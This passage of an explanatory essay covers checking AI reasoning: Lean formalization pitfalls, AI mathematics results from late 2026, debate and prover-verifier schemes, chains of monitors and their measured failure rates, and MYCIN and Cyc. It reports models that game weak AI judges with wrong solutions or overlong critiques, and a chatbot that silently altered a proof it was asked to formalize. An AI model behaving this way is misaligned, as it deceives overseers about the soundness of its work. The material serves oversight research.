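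No software can tell whether a theorem's statement expresses what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose somebody writes it in Lean as "for every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, such that q − p is at most 2." This version doesn't require p and q to be different, so a proof can use the same prime for both, and Euclid proved that there is always a prime larger than N.

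If the author notices this and adds that p and q must differ, the statement is still trivial to prove. Natural numbers in Lean cannot be negative, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. A proof can therefore pick any two primes above N and call the larger one p. Either proof would be valid, and Lean would accept it, but neither would show anything about twin primes. A person who proved a famous conjecture in three lines might become suspicious, but an automatic search set to stop at the first proof Lean accepts would return this one.

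A correct statement can come with an incorrect explanation. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The theorem was that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the check had succeeded might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

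Bastounis and colleagues then found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's most prominent result. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five more, so it proves less. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the pressure than the paper does, by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean check gives no reason to believe the paper is right, and that readers should examine the paper as they would any other. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two separate proofs.

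This is a small-scale example of an account that differs from the real computation. The kernel has checked the code, not the paper that people can read, so mathematicians who study the paper to understand why the theorem is true may be learning an argument that nobody has verified.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They rank this task as harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve in all cases. Like Rao's theorem, this result concerns what is possible across all cases, so it doesn't establish how often a careful translator would make mistakes on an ordinary paper.

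### AI mathematics in late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger collection of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%. It adds that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

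OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and the first errors appeared within a day. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen others. Reports differ on whether outside experts or the company's own audit found the wrong sign. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, so they had not been checked by Lean's kernel, which catches errors of this kind that a tired reader can miss.

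Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs will turn out to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the proofs that have not been formalised, which are the majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven noteworthy, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This is one specialist's small sample, but it suggests that the share with Lean proofs may be lower than the overall 42% among the results experts care about most.

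Checking a result usually takes less work than finding it, but the reverse may be true for the papers without a Lean proof. A long argument in prose is therefore not a useful certificate. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. A referee may need weeks or months to check a difficult paper, and some of these are barely readable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

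Independent checks have gone furthest on the results that came with Lean code. De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community had run the Navier–Stokes proof, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. Leech and colleagues report an outside replication of the check on one of the most striking October results. That result rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are spread out, in a region where nobody had been able to before. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for the kind of slip in the twin prime example.

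In the largest case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had used its model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Instead of a paper, he released about 17 million lines of Lean, which would fill 340,000 pages at fifty lines to a page. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean had run the code and had "full confidence" in the proof, Hindustan Times reported. If this holds up, people have excellent grounds to believe a deep result even though nobody has read a proof of it. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof about the limits of efficient calculation. Anthropic's proof passed three separately written checkers, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

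The length of a formal proof is also a misleading guide to how hard the argument is to follow. An OpenAI model's proof of a conjecture about distances between points took 18 pages of prose, but Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the Lean version grew to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. Alpöge's code could also contain a readable argument that is hard to see.

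A proof checker cannot settle a dispute about whether a theorem is the one people wanted. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued that the code proves only that some limit of approximations exists. He said the official description of the prize problem excludes such a proof unless further arguments establish the limit's properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the company, and the committee took a far more favourable view, but running the code again would not show who is right. Someone who knows enough physics has to read the theorem's statement and see what it leaves out.

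### What understanding adds

More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of the subject, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Terence Tao, another medallist, said in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI said more mildly that publication is the start of a process, and that people still need time to understand the results and fit them into what they already know.

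Understanding a proof has practical uses, even for operators, who have different aims from mathematicians and might be content with a verified answer that taught them nothing. If one assumption of a theorem turns out to be slightly false in the case at hand, a person who understands the proof can often tell whether the conclusion still holds. The kernel's check shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions exactly as written. Understanding also helps people notice that they have asked the wrong question. Anyone who reads the trivial proof about twin primes will see this mistake, but knowing only that Lean accepted the proof doesn't reveal it.

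### From theorems to plans

A plan for a vaccine or a tax reform doesn't come with a formal checker, because the behavior of rivers and voters doesn't follow from definitions the way the properties of mathematical objects do. To get a formal guarantee about a plan, somebody has to supply a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the relevant part of the world behaves, and state precisely what must not happen. Lean can then check that, if the model is right, the plan avoids that outcome.

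Suppose a reservoir overflows at 100 units of water and now holds 60. An AI proposes opening the gates on any day that starts with 90 units or more. In the model, at most 8 units flow in each day and open gates release 10. The level stays below 98 on a day that starts below 90, and falls by at least 2 on any other day. Under these assumptions, the reservoir is certain never to overflow, even though nobody can predict the level on a given date. But if a storm brings 25 units on a day that starts with 89, the reservoir overflows. The proof is still valid, but the assumed limit of 8 units a day was wrong. The proof also doesn't cover the effects on farmers downstream, whose fields might flood each time the gates open.

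With a certificate of this kind, operators don't have to follow how the system found the plan, but they do have to judge the model and the definition of harm. This is a great improvement when both are short and well tested. Engineers work hard to make a computer chip behave like its logical description, so a proof about the description is good evidence about the chip. The method also suits software. De Moura recalls in Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, which limited the practice to critical areas such as cryptography. AI may now make such proofs much cheaper, and e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* describes companies that hope to sell them for chips and for the control software of aircraft and nuclear plants.

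Software can meet its specification and still be unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had relied on one sensor at a time and assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly. A proof that the code met its specification would not have revealed either mistake.

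For a tax reform, the model would have to cover how millions of people respond to the new rules, and economists disagree about much simpler questions. The AI could write the model itself, but its operators would then have to decide whether to trust a model that might be as long and unfamiliar as the reasoning it was meant to replace. Some researchers want to build systems around explicit models that people can inspect, which would help only if the models stay readable. The definition of harm raises Armstrong's old worry that the system will sacrifice whatever its designers leave out. A search for plans that pass the check may favour those that exploit the omission, just as a search for proofs will return the trivial one.

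People can also check some plans by trying them out. Given Yudkowsky's DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, biologists can make the protein, measure its shape, and test it in cells, then in animals, then in patients, without following the reasoning behind it. Such tests take years and can miss rare or delayed harms, but medicine already relies on them for drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Such trials depend on being able to start small and stop, as when a government tries a tax reform in one region first. If a plan has to be carried out everywhere at once, or does its damage only after it is too late to turn back, the operators cannot adequately test it before they decide.

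## Can AI systems help people check longer reasoning?

If operators cannot prove that a plan is safe or test it on a small scale, they have to judge the reasoning behind it, which may be too long for them to read. To help them, the 2012 commenter proposed a chain of monitors in which each AI checks a more capable one.

Another participant in the 2012 discussions raised an objection that applies to any such chain. A program able to summarise a plan would have to be highly intelligent, and its summary would presumably come without alternatives for comparison or an explanation of how the program produced it. A second machine that checked the summary would also need checking.

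This regress stops wherever people can easily confirm what a machine reports. Suppose a monitor reviews a 10,000-step plan for distributing a vaccine. If it reports only that every step is sound, the operators have to trust it. If it reports that step 6,214 relies on a storage temperature that the manufacturer's manual rules out, they can check the manual and confirm that the plan is flawed, whether or not the monitor is trustworthy. But a monitor that reports nothing may have missed a flaw or concealed one, so operators need some reason to believe that it would have reported any flaw that was there.

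### Debate between two systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using competition to give AI systems a reason to expose flaws in each other's arguments. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so Bob gains by exposing a flaw in Alice's argument. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

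Chess shows how much reading a debate could save. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five for each side, leads to 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, end positions. A person who looked at one per second would need about 87 million years to see them all.

Most of that tree doesn't affect the result. Suppose the computer scores end positions by counting pieces, and concludes that White can win exactly one pawn. To prove that White can get at least a pawn, it has to show one good move at each of White's turns and every possible reply by Black, which makes 35⁵ = 52,521,875 end positions. To prove that White can't get more, it has to show one good reply by Black to every possible move by White, which makes the same number again. The two sets share a single end position. The smallest tree that proves the result therefore has

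35⁵ + 35⁵ − 1 = 105,043,749

end positions, according to a formula that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published in 1975. At one per second, that is still more than three years of reading.

Suppose Alice claims that White can win at least a pawn, and Bob denies it. Alice plays White and Bob plays Black for ten moves. If both play perfectly, Alice finishes at least a pawn ahead exactly when her claim is true, so the judge only has to follow those ten moves and count the pieces at the end.

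Those ten moves are evidence only if Bob would have found a better defence had one existed, whereas the tree of 105 million positions would prove the result whoever produced it. The judge avoids nearly all the reading but has to rely on the players' skill.

### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues stated the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory computers need to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge can confirm answers to problems in the class NP when given a certificate, such as a satisfying assignment. If it judges a debate with polynomially many turns and both sides play optimally, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve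 with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially many steps.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to state how many lie in each half of the range, and if her two counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat this. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can settle the dispute with some additions and that one test, without counting the primes.

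The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. It also assumes that the judge applies a fixed rule without error, and this rule can be designed separately for each problem. Real debaters are neural networks, and training may not bring them close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy, since they didn't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also wanted the two sides to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute.

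A human judge may be unable to check a step that the algorithm could check. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, claims the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. The other, Bob, defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute down to a single inference. Even if the inference is simple, it may contain terms the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues didn't know how well people can check the logic of such sentences. Debate is therefore better suited to arguments that are merely long than to arguments that use unfamiliar concepts.

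A debate also follows only one line of argument, while the case for a tax reform usually rests on many weak pieces of evidence. One debater could summarise the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works if the pieces simply add up, but Irving and colleagues were not sure it would work otherwise.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always identify the wrong half because he has enough computing power to count the primes himself. A weaker Bob might know that Alice's argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

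Suppose Alice wants to convince the judge that the product of two 300-digit primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Bob can run a standard test that quickly shows the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of the thousand claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and he has no practical way to find them. Alice doesn't know where they are either. If the rules require Bob to pick out a false claim, he has to guess, and Alice can split whichever range he picks into a thousand more.

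Here Bob could win by showing the judge the test, if the rules allowed it. Other questions may have no such shortcut, and then the judge can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one whose flaw is too well hidden for Bob to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that such obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. An obfuscated argument is worse for operators than one that is merely long, because even a critic as capable as the planner can't help them.

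In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a form of debate that avoids the problem. An honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many. Unlike the original method, it also handles systems that involve chance. However, the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a human could judge. For a large change to a piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part of the code works. The method doesn't help with a plan whose justification nobody can write out at a manageable length.

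Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she can't find a bad estimate, Bob wins.

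In the example of the large number, Bob could give each of the thousand ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know which range contains a factor, so she can't tell which estimate to challenge. Together, the estimates also allow a substantial chance that at least one range contains a factor, so they don't support her conclusion that the number is prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing.

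An honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose the number really were prime and Bob gave the same estimates. Each would be too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, but a thousand such errors together could cast enough doubt on the true conclusion that the judge would reject it. Alice can still win if she finds one stable argument for the same conclusion, just as a programmer can support a claim about code with many tests, none of which is decisive alone. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. A version dated July 2026 corrects it.

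A long chain of inference in which every step must be correct is a typical example of an unstable argument. Operators who relied on this method should therefore expect to reject some good plans because the planner could not find a more stable argument for them.

### Training a system to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a system to write solutions that a weaker system can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems, using models from the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate on these solutions than on those the model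 wrote before this training.

The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that convinced the verifier. In its helpful role the solutions had to be correct, and in its sneaky role they had to be incorrect. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and people found the helpful solutions easier to judge, even though the prover's rewards came only from the verifier and an answer key. By the end, the helpful solutions were correct more often than the original model's, and people could judge them equally well. The helpful solutions were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

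The experiment bears directly on the 2012 argument, at least for school mathematics. The solutions became unreadable because the training rewarded only correct answers, and a different reward kept them readable while performance still improved. But performance improved less than it did with the answer-only reward, which supports Yampolskiy's view that requiring explanations reduces performance. The method also needed the correct answers to the training problems, which nobody has for a new tax policy. The experiment made solutions easier to check, but it didn't test whether they showed how the model had reached its answers.

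The gap in computing power between the two models also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped, but they suspected that a very weak verifier cannot do the task and that a prover of the same size as the verifier can easily predict its mistakes. If so, each monitor in a chain would have to be weaker than the system it checks, but not too much weaker.

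### Debate with a weaker AI as judge

Developers often have no answer key and use another AI system's verdicts as the reward in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging a stronger one. When the judge saw only the solution, the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic as well, giving it a higher reward in that role when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic added, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

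Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

When the researchers set no limit on the length of critiques in debate, the critic wrote longer and longer ones, and the judge, which favoured long texts, sided with it on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may keep a critic from explaining a complicated error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach systems to exploit the judge.

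A critic doesn't always help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. The judges could see the whole problem. In many earlier successes with debate, the debaters could quote a text that was hidden from the judge, so those tests partly measured how well the debaters found evidence. A critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and made no measurable difference in the other two.

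In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once there was a critic, often just summarising what the critic had written. These differences may explain the results, but with only five pairings that is still a hypothesis. It fits the earlier point about certificates, since a reported flaw is useful only if somebody checks it. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement.

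### Debate with people as judges

The largest recent experiment with human judges gives debate modest support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement on a little-known subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI instead argued for one of the statements and answered the participant's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

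The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% accuracy is too low to rely on for an important decision, since guessing would be right half the time. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, roughly a hundred in each, and with groups of that size the difference between 57.6% and 48.8% could be due to chance. Accuracy was higher when the researchers pooled the judgments of small groups and gave confident members more weight, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Across the debate conditions, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments had ratings that high.

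Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. If AI judges take over some of the checking from people, accuracy may therefore fall at that step.

Presentation can sway human judges even when both sides keep to the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

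The experiment probably overstates the danger because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never got to point out the trick, as it would be expected to do in a real debate. But the experiment may also understate the danger, because the tricks came from written instructions, and a system trained over many thousands of debates might discover much more effective ones.

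How much these errors matter depends on what the operators are deciding. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines how developers might argue that an AI research assistant trained through debate won't sabotage their work. The argument needs evidence that the assistant has become good at debate, that success in debate makes it mostly honest, and that it stays honest in use. It also needs a setting that tolerates some errors. Research can often tolerate them because later work may expose a false result, but a plan that people carry out everywhere and only once cannot.

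### Chains with several steps

The commenter's proposal allowed for a chain of many steps, any of which could fail. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would fail. They measured how well models of different strengths did in several games between an overseer and another system, then calculated the results of a chain in which each system is overseen by a weaker one and, if that succeeds, oversees the next.

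They measured strength in Elo points, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win ten games for every one they lose. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best chain of debates succeeded 51.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% a judge would score by picking a side at random. In a game where the overseer had to spot a hidden malicious function in a program, the figure was 10.0%. The models in these games are now old, but newer overseers will also face newer systems, so the gap in ability matters more than the models' age.

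Splitting one large step into several smaller ones can greatly improve the odds of successful oversight, from about 5% to about 95% in some cases that Engels and colleagues calculated. But every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time. To reach 90%, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. In games where the overseen system has the advantage even over an overseer of equal general ability, a single step gives the best odds.

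Engels and colleagues played out only single steps and calculated the rest, assuming that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. That assumption is doubtful if the monitors are similar models with similar blind spots. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI tools that review scientific papers, describes a comparison of AI and human reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. On a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human review scored 48.2%. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with each other much more than human reviews did.

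Groups of AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues had a similar weakness. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. Groups of seven drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the groups of identical models, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct view than an incorrect one. If operators build a chain of monitors from several versions of one model, later monitors may therefore approve mistakes that earlier ones missed.

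## Did readable knowledge representations make older systems understandable?

Monitors and debates help people cope with reasoning that is too long for them to read. The 2012 commenter's first suggestion, readable knowledge representations, was meant to prevent that problem. The commenter thought such representations already made many AI systems "transparently debuggable". Researchers had been building these systems since the 1970s, and some had studied what users learned from reading the results.

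### Asking MYCIN why

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that helped doctors identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and choose drugs. Its knowledge consisted of hundreds of if-then rules from specialists. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that could conclude something about its identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions. Those conditions became new goals, and MYCIN prompted the doctor for facts it couldn't infer.

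*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. Programmers composed every rule from a library of 60 building blocks. MYCIN stored one rule's conclusion as `CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800`. Each building block had an English template, so MYCIN could print this as strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is Neisseria, a type of bacterium. It also recorded every goal it pursued and which rules succeeded or failed.

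In one consultation, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints an explanation that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions are already met, since the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN prints that Rule 003 uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

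The HOW command goes in the other direction, showing where a finding came from. When the doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism can live with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 027, which gave that possibility 0.8 and gave 0.2 to the possibility that the organism lives only without oxygen. When the doctor asks about the result of the staining test, the program shows that the doctor supplied it in answer to question 11.

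The arithmetic is just as easy to follow. MYCIN takes the certainty of the least certain condition in a list and multiplies it by the number in the rule. If the other conditions of Rule 037 are certain, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

All this supports the commenter's claim about debugging. A specialist who knows that MYCIN has named the wrong organism can follow the trace back to a bad rule or a mistyped answer and correct it. Nobody could do that by reading a neural network's parameters.

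### Rules without reasons

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, wanted to use its rules to teach medical students through a second program called GUIDON. He expected this to be easy because MYCIN could already explain its reasoning. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he recalls his surprise at how little the explanations helped students.

One of his examples is the rule that doctors should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this explanation. A student who asked it for the reason could learn only that the child was under eight and that there was a rule. The student would need to know about the teeth to see that doctors should break the rule when the infection is likely to kill the child and no other drug will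 work.

The order of MYCIN's questions was also misleading. The program asked about alcoholism before steroids only because it tried rules in numerical order, and somebody had entered the rule about alcoholism (number 535) before the one about steroids (number 543). A student might look for a medical reason for this order. Some conditions in the rules served only to prevent silly questions. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic, because its author assumed that children don't drink. A student could easily misread this rule to mean that alcohol makes infections more likely only in adults.

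Some of the reasons missing from MYCIN's rules could have been included. Clancey wrote a demonstration program that restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the general course of an infection. Its explanation for a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis was that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria into the lungs, and that their defences are weak. But this kind of explanation has no natural stopping point. Clancey noted that a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonding. Where to stop depends on what readers already know and how much they need to understand.

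Doctors often couldn't justify their own rules either. When Clancey's group asked them for reasons, they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously followed. A justification added afterwards doesn't record how the doctor or the program reached the advice, even if it is medically sound.

Clancey also doubted that MYCIN would diagnose better if it reasoned from causes, because doctors can't directly observe many of the intermediate stages of an infection. A good problem solver may therefore need quick rules for reaching an answer and a separate body of theory for defending it. Operators would then have to read both and check that the theory supports the rules.

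A specialist debugging MYCIN already knows roughly what the right answer is, an advantage that operators of a more capable system would lack. Like Clancey's students, they could see which rules the system had applied but would have to learn elsewhere whether those rules were good.

### English words in a program

MYCIN's explanations look more informative than they are, partly because they are in English. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott made fun of colleagues who named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advises him to call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something (reproduced in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

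The same test can be applied to MYCIN. If a programmer replaced NEISSERIA with G0034 throughout the program, MYCIN would draw the same conclusions, but a doctor could no longer make sense of them. The doctor supplies most of the meaning. Clancey noticed that MYCIN's knowledge base didn't include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A doctor who sees the name in a rule thinks of what he knows about the organism, and may expect the program to draw conclusions it can't draw.

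Even small words can mislead someone reading a program's knowledge representation. McDermott spent three pages on "is a", according to Ireson-Paine, in a review also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Suppose a program contains the link "penguin is a bird", and its inference procedure copies every property of birds, including flight, to anything linked to them this way. The link looks correct to an English speaker, but the program will conclude that penguins fly.

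Similarly, a reader could mistake the 0.8 in one of MYCIN's rules for just a probability. Clancey explains that in rules about causes, the number generally also reflected how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a rare but deadly organism might get a higher number than its probability justified. He came to regret labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and later wrote that a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

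Programmers disagree about how serious this problem is in ordinary software. In *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, an online discussion, one participant argued that security reviewers do worse once they see the source code, because the names suggest what each part is for. A programmer may have written a function to compute X and later extended it to compute Y, which it gets wrong 0.01% of the time, and reviewers who trust the name will never test for Y. Another participant replied that testing from outside covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, whereas people with access to the code can prove things about all of them. Access does make such proofs possible, but only if reviewers examine what the code does, which takes far longer than reading the names.

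### Cyc

MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project meant to cover common sense in general. His staff wrote down everyday knowledge that textbooks leave out, such as that you have to be awake to eat and that you can't remember events that haven't happened yet (Lenat, 1995).

Lenat made the case for this approach shortly before his death, together with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes a knowledge base of tens of millions of assertions that took 2,000 person-years to write by hand. Lenat and Marcus illustrate its use by inferring that a person who sees his daughter take her first step is smiling. Daughters are children, and people love their children, so he loves her. A first step is a significant accomplishment,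 the accomplishments of people we love make us happy, and happy people smile.

Formally, Cyc assumes that he isn't smiling and derives a contradiction. It can then answer "why?" by printing the complete chain in stilted but readable English. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long within seconds, with the source of every fact and rule. They thought language models were untrustworthy without something like this, and proposed combining them with Cyc's approach.

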